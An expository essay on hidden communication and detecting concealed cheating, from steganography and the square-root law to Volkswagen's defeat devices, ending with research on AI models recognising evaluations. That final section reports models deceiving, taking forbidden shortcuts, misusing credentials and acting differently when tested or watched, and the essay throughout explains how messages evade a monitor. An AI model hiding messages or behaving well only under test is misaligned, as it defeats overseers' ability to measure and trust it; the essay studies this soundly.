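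A caller can encrypt what he says without disrupting the call, but he has to reveal the number he is dialling so that the phone company can connect him. He can only hide that he is the one calling it. Anderson and Petitcolas describe American criminals whose phones kept switching between other customers' identities, and French drug dealers who drove around with a cordless handset until they picked up a stranger's dial tone. These methods take more effort than encryption, and they usually involve stealing service from someone who may notice the charges.

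Web traffic has the same weakness. Encryption conceals the text of a page, but a page with three large photographs produces a different pattern of data from a page of plain text. In 2018 Payap Sirinam and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise such patterns in traffic on Tor, a network that passes encrypted data through several relays to hide who is communicating with whom. The trained model picked the right website out of 95 about 98 per cent of the time. The task was easier than real surveillance, because a program had made all the visits and every visit went to a site on the list. In 2022 Giovanni Cherubin, Rob Jansen and Carmela Troncoso tried the method on real users' traffic. Accuracy was above 95 per cent when they monitored five popular sites but fell below 80 per cent with 25.

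People can completely hide the volume and timing of their messages if they are willing to use extra bandwidth for filler. Suppose two embassies keep a line open and send one encrypted kilobyte every second, filling it with random digits when they have nothing to say. An eavesdropper sees about 86 megabytes every day, even during a crisis, and can tell that the line exists but not which days are busy.

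### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out the standard model of steganography in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other. If he finds a cipher, he will put them both in solitary confinement, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look innocent. The warden is the tester, and he knows their method but not the secret key they share.

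Simmons used the story about prisoners to interest academics in a problem from classified work. As Anderson and Petitcolas explain, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report facts such as the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to consider whether the other's equipment could send out forbidden facts hidden among the permitted ones.

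A simple method is to hide the message in a photograph. A computer stores the brightness of each dot in a black-and-white picture as a number from 0 to 255. Alice can replace the last binary digit of each number with a digit of her message, which changes the brightness by at most one step. Nobody will see the difference, but Anderson and Petitcolas warn that an alert warden can easily detect it with a computer. The last digits of a real photograph have patterns that the message disturbs.

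Alice's letters therefore have to pass the warden's statistical tests as well as look innocent when he reads them. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed treating the warden's task as a hypothesis test. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) describes this as one of two common ways to define security in this field. The null hypothesis is that Alice's letters come from the innocent distribution, and the alternative is that they come from the distribution her method produces.

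Cachin measured the gap between the two with relative entropy:

D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that an innocent Alice would send the letter x, Q(x) is the probability that a guilty Alice would send it, and the sum runs over all possible letters. The result is in bits. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the warden can do no better than guess. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* compares this standard with Shannon's idea of perfect secrecy for ciphers, and calls it the only truly secure strategy when a statistical model of the innocent messages is available.

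If the relative entropy is small but not zero, it still limits what the warden can do. Suppose he is determined never to punish an innocent prisoner, so that α is zero. Whatever test he uses, it sorts letters into those he passes and those he flags. Sorting throws information away, so the relative entropy between the sorted results cannot exceed ε, the relative entropy between the letters themselves. An innocent letter always passes and a guilty one passes with probability β, so the relative entropy of the sorted results is log₂(1/β). This cannot be more than ε, and therefore

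β ≥ 2^(−ε).

If the warden accepts no false alarms, he misses at least half of the guilty letters at a relative entropy of one bit, and at least 93 per cent at a tenth of a bit. He can catch slightly more if he accepts some false alarms. If he is willing to punish 5 per cent of innocent prisoners, he can catch at most about 17 per cent of guilty ones at a tenth of a bit.

The guarantee weakens as Alice writes more. Suppose that an innocent Alice begins half her letters with "Dear" and half with "Hello", while her secret method leads her to use "Dear" 60 per cent of the time. For a single letter the relative entropy is about 0.03 bits, and a warden who allows no false alarms will miss her at least 98 per cent of the time. If the letters are independent, their relative entropies add up, so after a hundred letters the total is 2.9 bits and she is guaranteed only a 13 per cent chance of escape.

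### Imitating innocence

Alice can bring the relative entropy almost to zero if she can produce innocent letters at will. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford describe the method in *Provably Secure Steganography*. The shared key gives Alice and Bob a rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible letter, in a way that looks random to anyone else. To send a 1, Alice writes ordinary letters until the rule assigns a 1 to one of them, then sends that letter and destroys the others. Bob applies the same rule to recover the digit. On average, Alice writes two letters for every one she sends.

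Every letter Alice sends is one she might have sent anyway. If she encrypts her message first, its digits look like coin tosses, so she keeps letters marked 0 and letters marked 1 equally often and the overall mixture stays the same. A warden who knows the whole method except the key would have to break the cipher to tell her letters from ordinary ones. The method is slow. At one digit per letter and five digits per character, an escape plan of a hundred characters takes five hundred letters. Alice could pack five digits into each letter, but she would then have to write about thirty-two letters for every one she sent.

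Hopper and colleagues also prove that every method needs this ability to produce innocent samples, because anyone who can communicate secretly in this way can use the same method to generate innocent-looking messages. Alice's letters must look innocent as a sequence as well as individually. Computers number the packets of data they send each other, and a warden would soon suspect Alice if she sent only packets with odd numbers, even though each one was normal by itself. Alice also needs some freedom in what she could innocently send. If the prison allowed only a printed card reading "I am well", she could hide nothing in it.

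Someone who writes letters can easily produce an innocent one, but to alter a photograph or generate one by computer so that it looks innocent, Alice needs to know the distribution of photographs. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) points out that nobody knows this distribution perfectly for digital media, so every practical scheme is imperfect. Ryabko and Ryabko (2009), in *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography*, add that perfect imitation can require an enormous program. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs the task, and show that when the innocent source is as complex as possible, a perfect system that hides messages at high speed must have complexity of the same order.

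The warden has a similar problem. Cachin assumed that both sides know the innocent distribution, but Rainer Böhme has argued that this is realistic only for artificial sources such as coin tosses or a random number generator. No finite collection of real photographs or letters is enough to determine their exact distribution. Alice and the warden each have a model of it, and whoever has the better model has the advantage. The warden can catch Alice if her model is crude, but if his own is crude he may miss her or flag innocent prisoners who own an unusual camera.

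*Kerckhoffs in Prison*, a later paper by Martin Beneš and Böhme, describes how a detector can fail in this way. Detection programs that learn from examples do worse when the suspect's pictures come from a different source from the examples, a problem Beneš and Böhme call "cover-source mismatch". Relying on a program in that situation is like judging the data from one psychology experiment by the spread of standard deviations that is sensible in another.

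Beneš and Böhme also find that Kerckhoffs's principle has to be extended here, because Alice must keep the original photograph secret as well as her key. A warden who obtained the original could compare it with the one she sent, and he would miss the message only if all its digits happened to match those already there. For a message of twenty digits, the chance is about one in a million. Even partial knowledge of the original helps him, such as a thumbnail or an estimate from the altered version, which he can make because neighbouring dots tend to have similar brightness. The auditor's bank statement serves the same purpose as the original photograph, since it is a separate record of what the bookkeeper's ledger ought to contain.

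Alice can avoid having to model photographs by hiding her message in the output of a program that writes text or draws pictures. Such a program can calculate the probability of everything it might produce, so she can match that distribution exactly. According to Beneš and Böhme, the warden then has to tell one source of apparent randomness from another. But Alice's concealment also depends on having a plausible reason to send machine-made text. If prisoners normally write their own letters, the warden can suspect her from the machine-made text alone, without finding the message.

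### The square-root law

Most hiders deviate slightly from the innocent distribution and hope to stay within its normal variation. How much they can hide then depends on how much data there is, as a simple case of favouritism illustrates.

Suppose an official has to divide small repair jobs between two firms by tossing a fair coin, but misreports a few tosses to favour his brother's firm. In 10,000 fair tosses the brother's firm would win 5,000 jobs on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the official adds an average of 50 jobs, a test of the total with a 5 per cent false-alarm probability catches him about 26 per cent of the time. In 1,000,000 tosses the standard deviation is 500, so he can add 500 jobs at the same risk. A hundred times as many tosses therefore let him steal only ten times as many jobs. If he keeps adding half a per cent of the total number of tosses instead, he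 is sure to be caught before long.

| Tosses | Extra jobs he can add at a 26% risk | As a share of all jobs | Risk if he always adds 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 40,000 | 100 | 0.25% | 64% |
| 160,000 | 200 | 0.125% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | over 99.99% |

This pattern is the square-root law. The amount that someone can safely hide grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the share that he can hide shrinks. This is because the relative entropy of a small change is proportional to the square of the change. If the official halves his bias, each toss gives the tester only a quarter as much evidence, so the official can bias four times as many tosses at the same risk and gain twice as many extra jobs. In each row of the table, the extra jobs in the second column produce the same relative entropy, about 0.72 bits.

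Andrew Ker and colleagues found the same relationship in digital images. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), they hid messages of various lengths in images of various sizes and tried to find them with four detection methods. The results followed the law closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for hiding methods that imitate innocent data imperfectly. The proof assumes that each element of the innocent data depends only on the one before it, in a way that does not change along the sequence, and that the hider makes each alteration independently. If the imitation is perfect, the amount that can be hidden grows in direct proportion to the amount of data.

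The square-root law also applies to radio signals. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) considered a sender who hides a weak signal in random background noise. The warden measures the total power he receives and checks whether it is more than noise alone would produce. Suppose the sender wants the warden's false-alarm and miss probabilities to add up to at least 0.9, whatever test he uses. Their proof implies that with 10,000 readings, her signal can safely have 0.28 per cent of the power of the noise. With a million readings, that falls to 0.028 per cent. If she tries to send more than the law allows, then as the number of readings grows, either the warden becomes certain to detect her or her partner cannot read the message reliably.

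Her partner can find a signal that the warden cannot because he knows where to look. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which the two agree in advance on a random selection of moments, roughly the square root of the number available, or about a thousand out of a million. The partner checks only those, while the warden has to examine all million. The pair need to share a secret that is longer than the message, but they can exchange it before the warden starts listening.

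The sender gains a further advantage if the warden doesn't know when she might transmit. Suppose she sends for one minute, and the signal raises that minute's reading by three standard deviations. If the warden knows which minute to check and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, he will catch her 91 per cent of the time. If he has to check all 1,440 minutes of the day and still wants false alarms on only 5 per cent of days, he must set a much higher threshold for each minute, which her signal will cross only about 16 per cent of the time.

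### When the law fails

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises treating the square-root law cautiously, because other reasonable models allow people to hide a fixed share of the data, however much there is. It suggests that the models differ mainly in their assumptions about which methods of hiding are realistic. The law holds only if the tester knows the innocent distribution and the hider cannot copy it.

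The tester may not know the coin's exact chance of heads. If she knows only that it lies between 49 and 51 per cent, and the coin is in fact fair, the official can report 51 per cent heads for ever, gaining 100 jobs in 10,000 tosses and 10,000 in a million. More data do not help her, because she doesn't know how many heads there should be. Bash and colleagues describe the same effect in radio, where random changes in the strength of the noise let a sender transmit hidden messages at a constant rate, even if the warden knows the range of the noise.

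This kind of uncertainty can hide a theft. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and its input and output instruments may disagree by about 1 per cent. The uncertainty in the annual balance is then about 80 kilograms. If someone takes the 8 kilograms needed for a bomb, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm probability detects the loss only 6 per cent of the time. Measuring more often with the same instruments does not help, because the error is the same each time. The inspectors would have to recalibrate the instruments or watch the plutonium in some other way.

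Alice can also escape the law by learning the innocent distribution as she goes along. A longer record gives the tester more evidence but also gives Alice more examples to copy. Bash and colleagues report a result by Scott Craver and Jun Yu, who showed that a model built from the innocent data can be good enough to hide a fixed share. This works only if Alice can replace part of the record. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that a steganographer can overwrite the innocent data, whereas someone transmitting by radio can only add to noise she does not control.

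### Removing the message without finding it

A warden who cannot detect a message may still be able to destroy it. Hopper and colleagues report that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply, "is father dead or deceased?", revealed that the wording was a code, though the censor did not know what it meant.

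The same approach can work in auctions. In 1996 and 1997 the United States government sold radio licences in an auction where firms could bid any whole number of dollars. US West wanted a rival to stop bidding for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, so it bid on licences the rival wanted elsewhere and ended those bids with the digits 378. The last three digits added almost nothing to the price, so US West could use them to tell the rival which licence the threat was about. This code was easy to read once somebody looked, but two firms with a shared key could have made the digits look random. The government later made bidders choose from a list of amounts, which removed the spare digits.

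Closing every such channel is seldom practical. Hopper and colleagues note that almost any choice can carry a message, even the length of a pause between two words. They cite a United States Department of Defense guide on secret channels in computer systems, which recommends limiting how much information such channels can carry where closing them would cost too much. A tester who can't stop two firms from exchanging a few digits a day may still keep them from exchanging a detailed plan to divide up the market.

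### Conduct that has to have an effect

Hiding a message's content does not hide the act of sending it. *Behavioral Security in Covert Communication Systems* (2019) criticises the prisoners' model for considering only the content of messages and ignoring the behaviour of the people exchanging them. Two strangers who suddenly start sending each other forty holiday photographs a night may attract attention, even if every photograph would pass the warden's test. Bash and colleagues make a related point about a prison that forbids all communication, where Alice has nothing to hide a message in because she cannot send even an innocent letter.

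Alice's letters can look exactly like innocent ones because her gain depends on what Bob does after he decodes them, not on how they look. The official is more like the bookkeeper whose auditor reads the bank statements. Each extra job for his brother appears in the record that the tester examines, so he can match an honest official's record exactly only by giving up his favouritism.

The same argument limits what he can gain from imperfect imitation. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley use a standard result that the false-alarm and miss probabilities of the best test add up to one minus a measure of the distance between the innocent and guilty distributions. That distance also limits how far the average of anything in the record can move. If the offender's gain depends only on what the tester can see, then

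extra gain ≤ range of possible gains × (detection probability − false-alarm probability),

where the probabilities are those of the test that makes the difference between them largest. Suppose that a dishonest firm could make anything between nothing and $1 million from a contract. If no test could flag it more than 5 percentage points more often than an honest firm, its dishonesty could earn it at most $50,000 on average. The bound is usually generous to the offender, and the official above gains far less than it would allow.

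The same conflict arises when someone moves goods. A lorry carrying half a tonne of contraband weighs half a tonne more than its declared cargo would account for. The driver can correct the weight by leaving behind half a tonne of the declared cargo, but then the delivery will be short. He can bribe the customer to sign for the full amount, but then the customer's stock will not match his sales. Each correction gives another person a reason to talk and moves the discrepancy into another record, and the driver succeeds if it ends up in one that nobody checks.

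Offenders can therefore keep their gain when it depends on something the tester does not observe. Suppose half of the repair jobs bring a profit of $100 each and the other half $300. The official can give each firm 5,000 of the 10,000 jobs but reserve all the valuable ones for his brother, who then makes $1.5 million instead of $1 million. The tester would miss this by counting jobs but would detect it at once by adding up profits, which requires knowing how much each job is worth.

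They can also keep it when honest conduct varies so widely that some honest party would have behaved as they do. A cartel's profit depends on its costs as well as its prices, and competition authorities seldom know the costs. Colluding firms with low costs may therefore bid as honest firms with higher costs would. The missing bids in Tsuchiura were incriminating because no level of costs could explain them in a competitive market. An authority that obtained the firms' accounts could also catch a cartel whose bids looked normal.

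Large records also give offenders some protection. By the square-root law, as records grow, an offender can hide a smaller share but a larger total amount, and some offenders need to hide only a fixed amount. Suppose a port handles a million containers a year, and 1 per cent of them have an innocent discrepancy between their weight and their papers. The number of discrepancies varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 100. A smuggler who needs one container adds one discrepancy to a total of about 10,000, and no test of the total will find him. Customs officers have to open containers, and if they open 2 per cent at random, he gets through 98 per cent of the time.

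An offender with enough time and money can change what counts as normal. Bash and colleagues imagine a network in which cheap, scattered transmitters produce noise, so that wardens never have a quiet background that would make a signal noticeable. Egypt did something similar with troops in 1973, when it repeatedly massed forces near the Suez Canal for exercises. Israel mobilised at considerable expense that spring, and no attack came. When Egypt massed its forces again in October, Israeli intelligence saw them and concluded that they were probably there for another exercise. Egypt attacked on 6 October. It could not have hidden an army beside the canal, but its repeated exercises had made the army's presence there weak evidence of war.

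## When the observed party can tell that it is being tested

A test shows how someone behaves during the test. To infer anything about the rest of his conduct, the tester has to assume that he behaves the same way when he isn't being tested, and he may not if he can recognise the test.

### Precise estimates of the wrong rate

If a restaurant kitchen leaves meat out of the fridge on one day in five, but the cook recognises unannounced health inspectors on nine visits out of ten and puts the meat away in time, the inspectors will find meat left out on only 2 per cent of their visits. After 10,000 visits, their 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent. More visits would narrow the interval but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

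The size of the error depends on four quantities. Let r be the share of tests that the observed party recognises, and r′ the share of ordinary occasions that he mistakes for tests. If he offends at rate a when he thinks he is being tested and at rate v when he doesn't, then

rate in tests − rate in ordinary life = (r − r′) × (a − v).

For the cook, the error is (0.9 − 0) × (0 − 20), or −18 percentage points. The error is zero if he behaves the same way whether or not he thinks he is being tested (a = v), or if he cannot tell tests from ordinary life (r = r′). A cook who suspected every solitary diner of being an inspector would put the meat away on most days, which is one benefit of random inspection.

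Repeated tests can still help to catch him, provided he recognises each one independently of the others. The last column of the table shows what happens if recognition isn't independent, for example because a friend at the council may be sending him the whole schedule.

| Share of tests recognised | Average rate of offences found | Caught in 10 visits | Caught in 100 visits | Caught in 100 visits, if he recognises all or none |
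|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 2% | 18% | 87% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 1% |

Inspectors who knew r could correct their estimate by dividing the 2 per cent by the tenth of visits that the cook failed to recognise, which gives 20 per cent. But a small mistake about r has a large effect. If they thought he recognised 80 per cent of visits, they would get 10 per cent, and if they thought 95 per cent, they would get 40 per cent. If he recognises every visit, no correction is possible.

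### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators certify new cars in a laboratory, where the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published second-by-second schedule of speeds. Because every car follows the same schedule, the results are easy to compare, but the test is also easy to recognise. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

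In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the on-road emissions of three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, for the International Council on Clean Transportation. They put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on five types of route in California, including motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove the Passat almost 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the five routes, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally met the limit, except on hills.

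Three cars are a small sample, but the comparisons ruled out most innocent explanations. Both Volkswagens met the limit on the rollers at California's state laboratory, so they weren't simply broken. The BMW's results showed that the instruments were not the problem and that a diesel car could be clean on the road.

The measurements did not show why the Volkswagens were dirtier on the road, and the researchers did not accuse the company of cheating. Steep hills and hard acceleration increase any car's emissions. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to certify its 2016 models, the company admitted using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

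In the laboratory r was close to 1, so regulators could have repeated the certification test for years without finding anything. On the road it was close to zero, because the researchers were measuring ordinary driving and the software had no sign of a test to detect. But road results also vary with weather, traffic and hills. When the European Union made road tests compulsory for new models in 2017, it at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, so a car that exceeded the limit by half could have passed.

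### Designing a test that people will cheat on

A regulator may have to rely on a laboratory test even though she knows that manufacturers can cheat on it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test for this situation, using car emissions as one example. The regulator commits to a test first. The manufacturer, who knows the test and wants approval however much his car pollutes, then decides how much to falsify. He can secretly make the car look cleaner than it is, but a bigger lie requires more spending on equipment or risks larger fines and more damage to his reputation.

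Suppose cars' true cleanliness scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the regulator wants to approve those that score 60 or more. Faking costs $1 million a point, and approval is worth $30 million. If she sets the pass mark at 60, manufacturers can profitably fake up to 30 points, so every car above 30 will pass.

She therefore sets it at 90. The maker of a car that scores 59 would have to fake 31 points, which would cost more than approval is worth, so he gives up. The maker of a car that scores 70 spends $20 million to fake the other 20 and gets approval. Every clean car passes and every dirty car fails, although 30 per cent of the scores are false. Only makers of clean cars cheat, so catching one cheating would not show that his car was dirty.

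Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test has to allow it. To give every clean car its best chance of approval without any faking, the regulator would have to approve any car that scores at least 60, but then makers of cars just below 60 would fake the missing points.

When approval is worth $50 million, even a pass mark of 100 is too low. Manufacturers would fake up to fifty points, and one approved car in five would be dirty. The regulator does better if she also approves some cars with low scores at random. For example, she gives a car that scores 55 a 10 per cent chance of approval. That chance is worth $5 million to the manufacturer, the same amount he would have left after spending $45 million to fake a score of 100. He therefore has no reason to fake, and his car usually fails. Under this rule, only about 2 per cent of the cars she approves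 are dirty.

The following table applies their formula to this example. It assumes that the regulator values each car by how far its true score is above or below 60.

| Value of approval | Score that earns the best chance | Clean cars approved | Dirty cars approved | Dirty share of approved cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 90 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $50 million | 100 | 100% | 1.7% | 2% |
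| $200 million | 100 | 40% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Any, if faking is free | none | 0% | 0% | – |

In the third row, she has to turn away most of the clean cars. If she approved every car that scored 100, she would have to give even the dirtiest cars at least a 50 per cent chance of approval to stop their makers from faking. In the last row, every car can show whichever score is most likely to be approved, so she learns nothing from the test. She rejects them all, since the average car would score only 50 without faking.

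Volkswagen's software was close to this last case, because copying a program into another car costs almost nothing. Cheating was expensive because it could be discovered outside the laboratory, and discovery eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. By raising the expected cost of cheating, road tests also make laboratory tests more informative.

The regulator can learn something even when faking is free if she can tell how much of it is going on, even if she can't tell which cars are involved. Suppose that 30 of 100 cars are clean and 70 are dirty, and that approving a dirty car does as much harm as approving a clean one does good. Her test normally grades 20 clean cars "good", 10 clean and 10 dirty cars "unclear", and the other 60 dirty cars "bad". The unclear cars are just worth approving as a group, so she approves 40 cars in all.

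If the manufacturer disguises some dirty cars as clean, the unclear group contains more dirty cars than clean ones, and the regulator rejects all of it. He can disguise at most 30 cars before the "good" grade becomes worthless too. That would put 40 cars in the "good" grade and get him the same 40 approvals as before. The regulator gets two-thirds of the benefit she would have if she knew the truth about every car. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when there are only two kinds of car, the best test of this sort always gives her at least half of that benefit.

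The regulator needs to know the cost of faking and the spread of true scores to design any of these tests. Manufacturers of clean cars also lose when she doesn't know each car's true score. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, where the regulator sorts the cars perfectly, faking can cost the manufacturer more than half of what he would have gained if she had known the true scores.

### AI models that recognise evaluations

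Companies that build AI language models test them for behaviour such as deception before releasing them, and the models can often recognise the tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Volkswagen had to write software specifically to detect emissions tests, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests during ordinary training.

One way to measure whether a model can recognise tests is to show it transcripts of conversations and ask which came from tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of the nine models in that study scored 0.83, which means that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one 83 per cent of the time. On transcripts in which a model carries out a task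 with software tools, the best score was 0.95.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and twelve models. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest. We can convert these scores into values of r if we assume that a model's suspicions follow bell curves of the same width for tests and for ordinary conversations. A model that mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary conversations for tests would then recognise about 54 per cent of tests if it scores 0.89, and about 26 per cent if it scores 0.76.

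These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. In one comparison, all the models rated conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like ordinary use than those written by other companies' models. The choice of model that wrote the transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their ratings, and ideally it would account for none.

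Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, found such remarks in 2.3 per cent of samples from OpenAI's o3 model and 0.9 per cent from o4-mini. Training the models not to deceive raised these rates to 4.5 and 5.5 per cent. In a separate training run meant only to improve a model's abilities, the rate rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent.

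The count is a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down. It also varies greatly from test to test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests, while Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the safety reports for its 2026 models, Anthropic describes the rate for Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than for earlier models, and Mythos 5's awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

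Anthropic looks for unspoken awareness by examining the model's internal computations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked a belief that the situation was a test to a particular choice the model made. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that these percentages do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic has published something like the formula's r but not a − v.

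### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI provides some of the best evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour. The researchers counted covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that o3's covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such remarks.

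Test recognition complicates the study's main result, that training against deception cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations. If the training had only taught o3 to recognise tests and behave well in them, o3 would have had to recognise about 97 per cent of them, but it mentioned being tested in only 4.5 per cent. Unless o3 recognised far more tests than it mentioned, most of the improvement was real, at least in situations like those in the tests. But in conversations that resembled ordinary use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI suggests test recognition as one possible reason for the smaller reduction, but warns that it measured the two results differently.

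Other models respond less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed similar remarks in openly available models and found small effects at most. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing awareness of being tested inside that model modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic suggests that the model may help with misuse more readily in ordinary use than in tests, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere.

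The effect can also change quickly from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, using one task, on two Anthropic models with and without a notice that they were in a benchmark. Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut 57 per cent of the time without the notice and 53 per cent with it. For Fable 5.2 the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. If both models were equally able to tell tests from ordinary use, tests would understate Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts by about seven times as much as Fable 5.1's. Even without the notice, however, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often than Fable 5.1. The author calls the results very tentative.

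Telling models that they may be watched has similarly uneven effects. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models had to follow a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored. The increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models.

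Recognising a test can even make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

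Hsu and Arnesen think the models' success depended on what they believed the test was for. Models succeeded in 61 per cent of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 23 per cent of runs in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which called for the opposite behaviour. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result shows that a tester can't assume that ordinary behaviour is worse than test behaviour, so she may not know whether to adjust her figures up or down.

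### Measuring behaviour in use

Some researchers conclude that evaluations are losing their value. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Better tests may help only for a time. Infobae reports OpenAI's view that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can detect even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

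The other response, which worked for diesel cars, is to measure ordinary use or something very close to it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that actively search for failures. According to Infobae, the audits caught models using credentials that were not theirs and inventing records, so models' ability to recognise tests has not stopped tests from finding misconduct. OpenAI also turned failures from an internal trial of a model into new tests, and reports that improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. Validity requires this kind of comparison between test results and conduct outside the test.

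The case for measuring in use is convincing for common misconduct, but weaker where a single failure could do great harm, because the measurement comes after release. Volkswagen had been selling its diesel cars for more than four years before researchers from West Virginia tested them on the road. The researchers' instruments could also measure the excess emissions directly, whereas a false statement from a language model may look much like a true one in the records.

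If only one conversation in 10,000 gives a model the opportunity to do something seriously wrong, an investigator has to examine about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such opportunity. She can create these opportunities much faster in a staged test, but then she has to estimate how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

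## What a negative result can and cannot establish

A negative result should reduce the tester's suspicion, but only to the extent that the test would probably have caught a guilty party. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 firms and believes that 100 of them are cheating, a prior probability of guilt of 10 per cent. If the test has a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, 855 of the 900 honest firms pass. If it detects 90 per cent of cheats, ten cheats also pass. The probability that a firm that passes is cheating is then 10 in 865, or about 1.2 per cent.

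The general rule follows from the same division. If p is the prior probability of guilt, a party is guilty and passes with probability pβ, and is innocent and passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − α). The ratio of these is

odds of guilt after a clean result = prior odds × β/(1 − α).

| Detection probability | Cheats that pass | Honest firms that pass | Chance that a firm with a clean result is cheating |
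|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10.0% |

In the bottom row the test flags cheats exactly as often as honest firms, so the authority has learned nothing.

The prior matters as much as the test. If half the firms are cheating, one that passes the best test in the table still has a 9.5 per cent chance of being a cheat. A firm from the more honest industry has the same chance after passing a test that detects 10 per cent of cheats.

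### Estimating the miss probability

The easiest way to estimate β is to try the test on known offenders, but these have already been caught, often by the same test. Suppose the test detects 90 per cent of careless offenders and 10 per cent of careful ones, and there are 100 of each. It catches 90 careless offenders and 10 careful ones, half of the 200. If the tester then measures its accuracy by running it again on those it caught, and chance affects each run independently, it will flag about 82 of the 100.

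Her test detects 50 per cent of all 200 offenders and 10 per cent of the careful ones, but she would conclude that it detects 82 per cent. If a party with a 10 per cent prior probability of guilt passed the test, and the false-alarm probability was 5 per cent, the probability of guilt would be 2.1 per cent using her figure, 5.5 per cent using the detection rate for all offenders, and 9.5 per cent using the rate for careful ones.

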